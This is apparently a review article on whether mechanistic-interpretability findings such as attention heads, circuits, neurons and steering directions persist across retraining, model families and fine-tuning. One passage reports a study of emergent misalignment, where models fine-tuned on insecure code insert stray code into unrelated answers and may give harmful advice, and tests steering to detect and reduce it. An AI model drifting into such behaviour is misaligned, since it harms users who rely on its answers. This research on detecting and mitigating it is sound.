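The neuron's activation rises from 2 to 20 while the output stays at 4. DeepFault treats a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 5, it would count this neuron as inactive in the first network and active in the second. The neuron's suspicion score could therefore change even though the network's behaviour had not.

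Swapping is exact in any MLP whose neurons all apply the same function. Rescaling is exact only if multiplying the function's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. ReLU has this property, but GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2 and Pythia, doesn't. Each neuron in Llama and Qwen multiplies two numbers together, and only one of them has passed through a curved function, so the other can still be rescaled exactly.

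As with neurons, one can reorder the attention heads in a layer without changing what the layer computes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where each head has its own weights, this holds exactly for every ordering. A layer of Pythia-410m has 16 heads, so it has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings.

Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 allow fewer orderings of their heads because groups of heads share some weights. Reordering the heads within a group or moving whole groups leaves the output unchanged, but moving a single head into another group would change what it computes. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, each head slot has its own fixed bias toward nearby tokens, so swapping heads generally changes the output.

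The residual stream allows a different kind of relabelling. Suppose it contains the vector (3, 1) and a component reads it with the weights (2, 5), which gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the vector to (−1, 3) and the weights to (−5, 2), and the result is still (−5) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 11.

Rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and add to it, is exact for a transformer without normalisation, the step that adjusts the size of the stream before each layer reads it. Whether it remains exact with normalisation depends on the type:

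- Llama and Qwen divide the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. They then multiply each entry by a learned number, but one can first absorb these numbers into the next weights, and the rotation is then exact.
- GPT-2 and Pythia also subtract the average of the entries. In the example, the quarter turn changes this average from 2 to 1, so the result would differ. To allow every rotation, one has to remove the average from everything that the model adds to the stream, then delete the subtraction step. Otherwise, only rotations that preserve the average are exact.
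- Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise each layer's output as well and multiply its entries by learned numbers before adding it to the stream. One generally can't rotate such a model exactly without changing its architecture.

Neurons within a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, but they can't be rotated, because the activation function is applied to each neuron separately. It therefore makes sense to look for a one-to-one match between the neurons of two models, but comparing their residual streams usually requires fitting a conversion from one to the other.

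Heads are harder to move between layers. A head moved from layer 10 to layer 3 would lose access to the outputs of layers 3 to 9. The move would be harmless only if the head didn't need those outputs and nothing in between responded to the head's own output. A head's layer, unlike its number, is therefore evidence about the computation. But the layer needn't be the same in every run, since the information the head needs may be available at several layers.

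Relabelling can't account for every difference between two training runs, because the operations above don't change a model's outputs, and models trained from different seeds give at least slightly different outputs. A sensible comparison still has to ignore the differences that relabelling alone could produce.

### Five kinds of correspondence

If two induction heads have different numbers and different weights, what would make them the same type of head? Trott compares this with the problem of classifying cells in neurophysiology, where researchers look at gene expression, function, timing and connections. He proposes five axes along which components of different models could correspond. Here they are with an example of the claim that each would support about induction heads:

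| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Each model has heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it |
| Positional | Its layer, or its depth relative to the whole network | These heads occur about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When it forms during training | They form after the model has seen about 2 billion tokens |
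| Relational | How it interacts with other components | They depend on an earlier head that attends to the preceding token |
| Configurational | Its place or shape in the space of weights or activations | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Two models may match on some of these axes and differ on others. Trott thinks induction heads are good candidates for generalisation because earlier research suggests they correspond across models on the first four axes, if position means relative depth. He measured heads that attend to the preceding token and found that the models matched more closely in when these heads formed than in where.

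The configurational axis needs the most care because reordering heads or neurons can move their weights to another region of weight space, even though it doesn't change what each one does, its layer, when it formed or its connections. A claim about such a region is therefore meaningful only if researchers have first aligned the two models, or if the claim concerns a property that relabelling preserves. The angle between two directions in the residual stream is one such property, because rotating the whole stream doesn't change it.

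Trott accepts that shared function is the minimum standard for counting two circuits as the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. He says the other axes, such as when a head formed and which layer it is in, still help to describe how circuits differ, and that these differences may be related to other differences between the models, such as their size. Agreement on several axes also gives more reason to believe that two circuits are alike.

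Developers locating faults have a more practical reason to look beyond function. They have to run a new model on suitable inputs to establish that one of its components has the same function as a component in the old model. If components reliably corresponded in position or connections, developers would know where to look before the new model failed. Function is also ambiguous if it means only inputs and outputs, since both formulas for exclusive-or give the same outputs for the same inputs.

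Trott also considers the objection that automated circuit discovery may make generalisation unnecessary, because a developer could search every new model. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar, if only to organise the results. The small overlap between EAP-IG and RelP is another reason to doubt that automated searches would be enough.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

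In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without working out what the algorithm is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Checking every such network would be impossible, so their test, congruity, uses a sample.

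The researchers make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, assuming this leaves the algorithm intact. They then measure how well a linear conversion can turn one network's activations into another's and back. A linear conversion can undo a rotation or a reordering, so neither counts as a difference.

In each round, they ask whether two variants of the first model are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model. They then ask the same question with the models' roles reversed. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds,

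congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models use the same algorithm, variants of one should be closer to each other than to variants of the other only about half the time. If this happened in 110 of 200 comparisons over 100 rounds, congruity would be 0.9. If it happened in 196, congruity would be 0.04.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

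They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the task with Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one throughout the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and the researchers could not say why. If the test is right, someone who understands how Pythia-160M does this task also understands how Pythia-2.8b does it.

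Their theory explains when similar activations are evidence of a shared algorithm. Let D be the distance between two interpretations and d the distance between the models' activations. Under their assumptions,

(d − s) / (r + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + s

Here, s covers how much the models' outputs differ and how imperfectly their activations track those outputs. It is unrelated to the count of yeses above. The number r describes how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, and ω describes how imperfectly the activations reveal the relevant parts of the circuit. The κ terms measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation can vary.

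The left side means that if activations differ by more than s, the interpretations must differ too. The right side gives a useful guarantee only when all its terms are small. An interpretation as vague as "the model somehow produces the right answer" has very different implementations, so its κ is large and similar activations prove little.

Testing for congruity doesn't require an interpretation, but researchers need a circuit to know which components they can alter safely. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had already found. If those circuits are only one choice among many, the variants may depend on that choice. The variants of a pretrained model also stay close to the original, so they may not represent every way to implement its algorithm. A retrained model might use the same algorithm with activations that no linear conversion can match, in which case the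 test could wrongly indicate a difference. Sun and Toneva compared models of different sizes and families, but not models that differed only in their seed.

### Strong and weak universality

Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that analogous features and circuits form across models, but it leaves open how similar they have to be. Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis lead to different predictions about retraining.

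Consider a task and a set of models, such as all the models that training the same architecture on the same data with different seeds could produce. Let C(m) be the circuit that model m uses for the task. Two circuits count as the same if they differ only by relabelling or by connections that don't affect how the circuit works.

Strong universality: C(m) = C(m′) for every two models m and m′ in the set.

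A set of models satisfies weak universality if one short list of circuits contains C(m) for every model m in the set.

If the strong version is true, so is the weak one, with a single circuit on the list. Under the weak version, the seed may determine which circuit a model gets. The list has to be short, because any model's circuit would appear on a list of all possible circuits. Two models with different circuits are enough to refute the strong version. It would be evidence against the weak version if researchers kept finding new circuits as they examined more models.

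Either version can hold for one axis and fail for another. For example, every model in a set might have induction heads that do the same job and depend on the same kind of earlier head, but the induction heads might be in different layers in different models. The claim that circuits are universal is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which models it covers and what has to match between them.

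Among the five models that made sign errors, Qwen has layers that always push towards a minus, while Llama has layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. If these are different mechanisms, strong universality fails across the five models, but weak universality could still hold with both mechanisms on the list. Nobody knows which version would hold if Alibaba retrained Qwen from many seeds. If strong universality held, a developer could expect the same push towards minus in every run. If only weak universality held, the developer would have to find out which mechanism each new model had before trying to repair it.

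## What changes when the same model is trained again

Training a model the size of Qwen-2.5-72B many times would cost too much, so the direct evidence about retraining comes from small models that differ only in their random seed. Researchers have compared what these models attend to, when and where their attention heads form, which inputs activate their neurons, and which algorithms they use. Two runs can match on some of these and differ on others.

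### Matching attention heads between runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 language models to find out whether retraining produces the same attention heads. They used 13 designs, each trained with two optimisers (algorithms that adjust the weights), which they count as 26 architectures. Twelve of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers, and the researchers trained each of these 50 times per optimiser. The thirteenth is the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and they trained it 5 times per optimiser.

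Because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, they matched heads by their attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table that records how much attention the head pays, at each token, to that token and to every earlier one. To score a head in one run, they

1. measured the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of a head in the same layer of another run, which is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same places;
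2. averaged this over 100 prompts;
3. repeated the comparison for every head in that layer and kept the highest average;
4. averaged these best matches over all the other runs.

For N runs, the formula is

stability of head h = (sum of h's best match in each other run) / (N − 1)

If there are three runs, and a head's best match is 0.9 in the second and 0.7 in the third, its stability is (0.9 + 0.7)/2, or 0.8.

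Stability here measures whether a retrained model has a head in the same layer that attends to the same tokens. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again towards the end. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

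When Bali and colleagues allowed each head to match any head in the other model, most of the best matches were still in the same layer or a nearby one. Heads in the middle layers matched heads across a wider range of nearby layers. Depth is therefore a fairly good guide to where a similar head will be in another training run, though less so in the middle of the network.

### What the stability score leaves out

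Taking the best match biases the score upwards, because the highest of eight numbers is usually well above their average, even if none of the eight heads corresponds to the head being matched. Bali and colleagues acknowledge a version of this bias when they attribute the slightly higher scores from matching across layers to the larger pool of candidates. Two heads in one run can also both match the same head in another. The 0.70 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the best of eight unrelated heads would score.

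The high scores in the first and last layers have a similar problem. Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single model and found that they were most alike in the early and late layers and least alike in the middle. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will closely match some head in another run, whether or not it has a particular counterpart there. The middle layers may therefore score lower partly because their heads are more varied.

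Prompt length also affects measured stability. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same entry for it. On a text of two tokens, a head that always attends to the preceding token and a head that always attends to the current one would have a similarity of 0.5, even though the only entry they share is the first token's. On 50 tokens, their similarity would be 0.02. Stability fell sharply when the researchers lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the shared entry may account for part of the drop.

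Even a perfect match wouldn't show that two heads have the same function. The attention pattern determines which tokens a head reads from, while other weights determine what it copies from them. Two heads that both attend to the preceding token would get a similarity of 1, even if one copies the token's identity and the other copies only whether it was a comma.

Bali and colleagues measured each head's importance by setting its output to zero and recording the rise in perplexity. They then correlated importance with stability within each layer. In later layers, less stable heads tended to be more important. If this is right, the heads a developer would most want to find again are the hardest to find. But they describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy", and a layer with 8 heads provides only 8 points for each correlation. Zeroing one head at a time can also understate a head's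 importance when other heads compensate.

### Training choices that affect stability

Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability was negative in all 18 versions with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (Two-layer models are uninformative here because the correlation is always 1 or −1.) Bali and colleagues therefore wondered whether keeping the weights small would make retrained models more alike.

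To test this, they trained every design with both Adam, a common optimiser, and AdamW, a variant with a different form of weight decay. Weight decay pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep moving it away from zero. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. The shallower models with MLPs gained little stability. Perplexity hardly changed, so the extra stability does not seem to reduce performance.

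Developers of large models commonly use weight decay, so the figure of 0.70, which comes from a model trained with Adam, may understate how stable the heads in those models would be. However, smaller query weights also tend to make a head spread its attention more evenly, and heads that do this have similar attention patterns whatever else they do. AdamW could therefore raise the score without making the heads' functions more alike. Comparing how matched heads affect the output, with and without weight decay, would help show whether their functions also become more similar.

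### The same time but not the same place

The pattern score can be used to find counterparts for any head in a model. Trott instead studied when and where one type of head forms, the type that attends to the preceding token. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and examined copies saved at 16 points during training. He scored each head by the average share of attention that went from a token to the one just before it in ordinary English stories. In a four-token sentence, where the first token has no predecessor, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would give a score of 0.8.

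In every run, the highest score in the model rose steeply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs, across model sizes and seeds, explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was faster and reached a higher peak.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the model with 14 million weights, the strongest of these heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

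The agreement in timing is only rough. The fitted curve puts the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000, and the early copies were saved at roughly doubling intervals. The training curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, but the average was also high between different sizes, at 0.95, because any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

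In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how the smallest Pythia model distinguishes the meanings of ambiguous words. When the model reads "marinated lamb", two heads in layer 3 attend from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that indicates the lamb is food. This attention rose during training along with the model's ability to distinguish meanings, and ablating the heads damaged that ability. Rivière and Trott report that they reproduced their analysis of this development across all seeds of the model.

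The two heads were sensitive to the informative word's position and part of speech. Searching a retrained model for "the heads that work out word meanings" could therefore turn up different heads depending on the sentences used, which would add to the ordinary variation between runs.

The clearest example of a capability changing location between runs comes from a much simpler task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Several runs learned to handle brackets that are far apart through attention in layer 1, but a run with another seed reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in layer 0. The paper calls this a "qualitatively different circuit" and leaves open whether the task has a unique solution. This one exception shows that the capability isn't always in the same layer,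 but not how often its location changes.

### Neurons that recur

Individual neurons seem to recur much less often than attention patterns do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating the activations of every pair of neurons from different runs over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

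Testing whether two neurons respond to the same inputs is stricter than testing whether two models contain the same information. If one run stores a feature in a single neuron and another spreads it over twenty, no neuron in the second run will match, though the feature may be there. The test is too lenient in another way, because neurons that respond to the same text can have different effects on the output. The results still matter for methods such as DeepFault, which identify individual neurons as possibly faulty, because those neurons would usually have no counterparts after retraining.

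### Networks trained to combine permutations

Comparing algorithms avoids having to match individual parts, but researchers must first work out which algorithm each run uses. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this in *A Toy Model of Universality* for small networks trained on group composition. A mathematical group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to name the single shuffle c that has the same effect as the two combined.

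According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers. The matrices are arranged so that multiplying those for a and b gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network then scores every possible answer:

score of c = trace of (matrix of a × matrix of b × matrix that undoes c)

The trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, undoing c cancels a and b, and the product is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. This matrix has the highest possible trace, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

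Addition on a clock face is a simpler group that works the same way. Its matrices rotate by 30° per hour, and the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, the network rotates by 300° and then by 90°. Rotating back by 30° for the correct answer, 1 o'clock, leaves 360°, which is the same as no rotation, so the score is 2 cos 360° = 2. Rotating back by 60° for the wrong answer 2 o'clock leaves 330°, and the score is 1.73.

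The correct answer scores only 0.27 higher than the next-best answer, so a little noise could reverse the result. But the network could also use rotations of 150° per hour, which make a valid clock because twelve of them add up to five full turns. On this second clock, 1 o'clock again scores 2, while 2 o'clock scores −1.73. Adding the two clocks' scores gives the correct answer 4 and no wrong answer more than 2. Mathematicians call each such way of turning a group into matrices a representation, and networks that learn several of them give the correct answer a larger lead.

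Chughtai and colleagues found two of the six non-trivial representations in their main network, which combined shuffles of five cards. The network learned one, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, after about 250 passes through the data, and the other after about 50,000. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the remainder left the loss unchanged.

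With other seeds and settings, networks varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, although they all seemed to follow the same general procedure. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. This task has only six representations to choose from, but a network could use any of 63 combinations of them. A developer could therefore know in advance which representations a retrained network might contain, but not which ones it would. If a damaged representation caused an error in one run, the network from the next run might not contain that representation.

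Researchers disagree even about the shared procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on the same task under identical conditions and described a different mechanism. Stander's team found circuits based on cosets, which are sets such as "all the shuffles that put the third card on top". This disagreement between two teams studying the same type of network is a reason not to treat "every run uses the same algorithm" as a direct observation.

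### The clock and the pizza

The best-known case of networks learning different algorithms for one task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with any number of hours. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add on a face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. The paper calls this the clock algorithm and reports that some networks use a different one, which it calls the pizza algorithm.

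Both start by placing a and b on the circle. The position of a is (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between successive numbers. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b). The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of a and b instead, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor points at half the angle of the sum, and the midpoint lies in the opposite direction when the first factor is negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle corrects for both the halving and the reversal. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. If the midpoint were on the opposite side, at 195°, doubling would give 390°, which is the same position.

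ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle using absolute values, which they compute easily, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP's outputs for every possible input to establish that it doubles the angle, but did not explain how the neurons do this.

The algorithms give a candidate answer c different logits:

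clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's logit for the correct answer when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour face, the correct answer gets a logit of 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for every sum.

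Networks of both types can reach 100% accuracy because they use several circles with different spacings, and numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues exposed the difference between the two types by removing some of the circles. With three circles left, a clock network still got every sum right, while a pizza network got 91.4% right. With one left, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and its errors were concentrated at particular distances between a and b. So two networks that behave identically can fail on different inputs once they are damaged, and knowing the algorithm helps to predict which ones.

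Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its learned attention a network could use, as opposed to attending to all tokens equally, and in some experiments also varied the network's width. Networks mostly used the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak, with a sharp transition between them. The researchers say that changes in initialisation can also lead to different algorithms, but their main experiments don't isolate that effect.

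The clock and pizza algorithms describe a minority of the networks that solved the task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the strict criterion for placing numbers in circles, and the figure was about 12% or lower for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

### Whether the two are one algorithm

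McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most of the other numbers, but you need both to identify 10.

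On their account, each group of neurons with the same frequency, or spacing around the circle, narrows down the answer in a similar way. A typical first-layer neuron adds a wave that depends on a to one that depends on b:

input to neuron = cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here n is the number of positions on the clock face, f is the frequency, and the φs shift the waves. ReLU turns the neuron off when the sum is negative, so the neuron is active only for some sets of numbers. A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisor except 1 to give exact remainders, so the sets are only approximate, and the network needs several frequencies to single out one answer.

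The evidence covers many seeds, settings and sizes of clock face. In networks made only of MLPs, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, the number of positions on the clock face, as their theory predicts. With 66 positions, where exact remainders are available, the networks tended to use frequencies that provide them. But in transformers, neurons after the first layer often needed a different kind of wave, so the simple description does not fit the whole network.

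Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one classed as a clock and one as a pizza, and examined the inputs to first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. The supposed clock network's activations were also strongest when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network.

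Changing the architecture, rather than the seed, did produce a different shape. When they gave the MLP the positions of a and b side by side instead of adding them first, the points spanned four dimensions and formed a torus (the surface of a ring). Adding the coordinates of a and b turns this torus into the disc.

The shared disc is good evidence that the first layers of the two networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the difference they measured at the output remains. They scored how little the correct logit depends on the distance between a and b, from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none, and the two networks in their main comparison scored 0.17 and 0.85. Networks can begin with the same representation and process it differently afterwards, so whether they have "the same algorithm" depends on how much of the computation the description includes. McCracken and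 colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. That level of description helps predict what kind of parts a retrained network will have, but it omits details a developer needs to know which inputs will fail after damage.

### Directions that match only after a rotation

Heads can differ between runs while the sum of their outputs stays similar. Bali and colleagues tested this by comparing the residual streams of retrained models, and found them consistently more stable than the attention heads. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between models. The heads were scored with a different measure, so we can't tell from the two sets of results exactly how much more stable the residual stream is.

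The measure also ignores rotation, so a retrained model whose residual stream was a rotated copy of the original's would count as a perfect match.

An independent researcher reports a difference of this kind in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that has not been peer reviewed. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed of Pythia-70m and tested how well it reconstructed the activations of other seeds. The test used explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. Explained variance was negative from the second layer onwards. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 when the researcher applied the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations before using the autoencoder.

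The fitted rotations looked random. In a space of 512 dimensions, the expected distance between a random rotation and no rotation is √(2 × 512), or 32, and the average for the fitted rotations was 31.99. Other statistics also matched those of random rotations. One would expect this if nothing in training favours one orientation of the residual stream over another.

It is less clear that the features are the same after rotation. The researcher gave the autoencoder random noise with the same average and correlations between dimensions as real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that aligned only the average and correlations might therefore produce about as good a reconstruction as one that aligned the features. It would be more convincing to show that the same autoencoder entries become active on the same text in both models.

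The post also reports an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 between the feature directions of different Pythia seeds, which is hard to reconcile with random rotation. If the spaces differ by a random rotation, the similarity between a feature's directions in two models should be close to zero, and even the best match among thousands of features should be only about 0.2. The two findings are consistent if the researcher aligned the directions before comparing them. Otherwise, one of them needs another explanation.

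According to the post, steering with directions taken from one Pythia seed had the opposite of the usual effect in other seeds. The researcher recommends rotating the directions first and predicts that this will improve steering, but has not yet confirmed it. If the prediction holds, a developer who had found the direction behind a failure in one run could convert it for a retrained model by running both models on ordinary text, without waiting for the new model to fail.

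## What carries over between model families and between fine-tuned versions

Developers seldom retrain a model with only the seed changed. More often, they switch to a model from another family, with a different architecture or training text, or they fine-tune the model they already have. A model from another family shares no weights with the old one. It may use a similar algorithm, or have similar parts at a similar depth, but there is no reason to expect components with the same number to do the same job. A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so much more might carry over.

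### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model with no attention heads. A Mamba layer passes information between tokens through a state, a set of numbers it updates at every token. Just before each update, a local convolution blends the token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Both models were trained on the same text and split it into the same tokens, so differences in data can't explain much of what the researchers found.

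Mamba has no attention heads to compare with Pythia's, so the researchers matched features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba layers for the feature whose activations correlated with it best. A correlation of 1 would mean the two features always rise and fall together. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681.

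Choosing the best of about 590,000 candidates inflates this figure, just as choosing the best head inflated the stability scores of Bali and colleagues. In this case, the researchers measured the inflation by matching Pythia's features to those of a random autoencoder with as many features and equally few of them active. The average had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. They also matched Pythia's features to those of another Pythia trained from a different seed, which gave 0.725, and to those of a second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia, which gave 0.806.

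Retraining the autoencoder on the same model accounts for 0.194 of the shortfall from a perfect match. Changing the model's seed adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds another 0.044. The last number may be a little too low, because Mamba's 24 layers offered twice as many candidates as the 12 layers of the second Pythia. Still, replacing attention with something quite different mattered less than retraining the autoencoder. Comparing individual neurons would not have shown this, since their best matches averaged only 0.291.

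Relative depth carried over too. The best match for a feature in layer 6 of Pythia was usually near layer 12 of Mamba, and both layers are halfway through their models. A feature for the phrase "more or less" was in those two layers. But matched features, like matched neurons, could still affect the output differently. Wang and colleagues point out that simple features can correlate better than complex ones without being closer in meaning.

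Mamba also has induction circuits, which the researchers describe as structurally analogous to those in transformers. Unlike transformers, however, Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, because its local convolution carries the information forward to the next token. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit and patched Mamba's state at the word "Ada" might therefore find nothing, because the information about "Ada" enters the state at "Quill".

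### Familiar heads in unfamiliar models

Some types of attention head recur in many transformers. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that move to the next item in a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion weights. The paper presents this as evidence for a weak form of universality. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also lists induction heads and heads that detect repeated words, but describes the results on circuits as mixed, partly because of the clock and pizza networks.

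Circuits seem to carry over better within a family than between families. On the indirect object identification task with Mary and John, Sun and Toneva found that the Pythia models were, on average, much more similar to one another than to GPT-2. Inherited weights can't explain this, because Pythia models of different sizes don't share weights, though they do share their training data and most of their design.

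It helps to know that a type of head probably exists somewhere in a new model, but the developer still has to find it. Even when a fault forms at a similar depth in two models, a repair that works in one may not work in the other. The wrong signs in five model families mostly formed at a similar depth, but the repair that worked well on Llama's integrals did almost nothing in Phi-4.

### Converting a direction for another family

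A direction in one family's residual stream has no meaning in another's, which may not even have the same number of dimensions. Researchers can try to convert it by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a matrix W:

activations of model B ≈ activations of model A × W

A direction v from model A becomes v × W in model B, where W is a fitted matrix. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such a conversion to move directions from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Each direction made the model answer in a particular language. The converted directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

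In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on examples of insecure code. Afterwards the models put code into answers to prompts unrelated to programming. On 115 such prompts, each original model did this 4 times, and the fine-tuned versions did it between 43 and 76 times. Training on insecure code can also induce harmful advice, which is much more serious than stray code, so these results may not apply to it.

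For each model, Syed subtracted the original's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned version's. Steering against the resulting direction removed stray code from 21 to 51 of the 115 answers, depending on the model. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length changed at most 2 answers, so the effect depended on the specific direction. The result for Gemma was less clear.

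He then converted each direction for the other three models. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the converted direction also removed stray code from 13 to 46 answers. Qwen's direction removed it from 46 of Llama's answers, compared with 51 for Llama's own direction. But random directions, and directions at right angles to the converted one, did about as well, so these results don't show that the directions transferred.

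Random directions had done almost nothing in Llama when they were as long as Llama's own direction. The obvious explanation is that the converted directions were longer, and that a large enough push in any direction stops a model from writing stray code. Syed also suspects that the receiving models are sensitive to disturbance. The conversions were weak because 115 prompts are very few for relating spaces with more than a thousand dimensions. Qwen's direction, converted for Gemma, separated the original Gemma's activations from the fine-tuned version's with 23% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Syed recommends finding the direction again in each family.

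### Why shared starting weights help

Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder a model's heads or rotate its residual stream, though retraining from a new seed can do both. Such changes leave the loss the same, and gradient descent changes weights only in ways that are expected to lower it. Rotating the residual stream without harm would also require coordinated changes to every component that reads from it or adds to it. Many fine-tunes use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, making such a widespread change even less likely.

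Head 3 of layer 5 therefore remains head 3 of layer 5, and a direction in the base model is at least a sensible thing to look for in its successors. It needn't keep exactly the same meaning. Suppose a probe with weights w and offset b gives an input with activations a the score w · a + b. If fine-tuning changes the activations by δ, the score becomes

new score = w · a + b + w · δ

If δ is at right angles to w, the probe's scores don't change. If w · δ is the same nonzero value for every input, all the scores shift by the same amount, so the probe still ranks the inputs correctly but its cut-off is in the wrong place. The ranking gets worse only if w · δ differs from one input to another.

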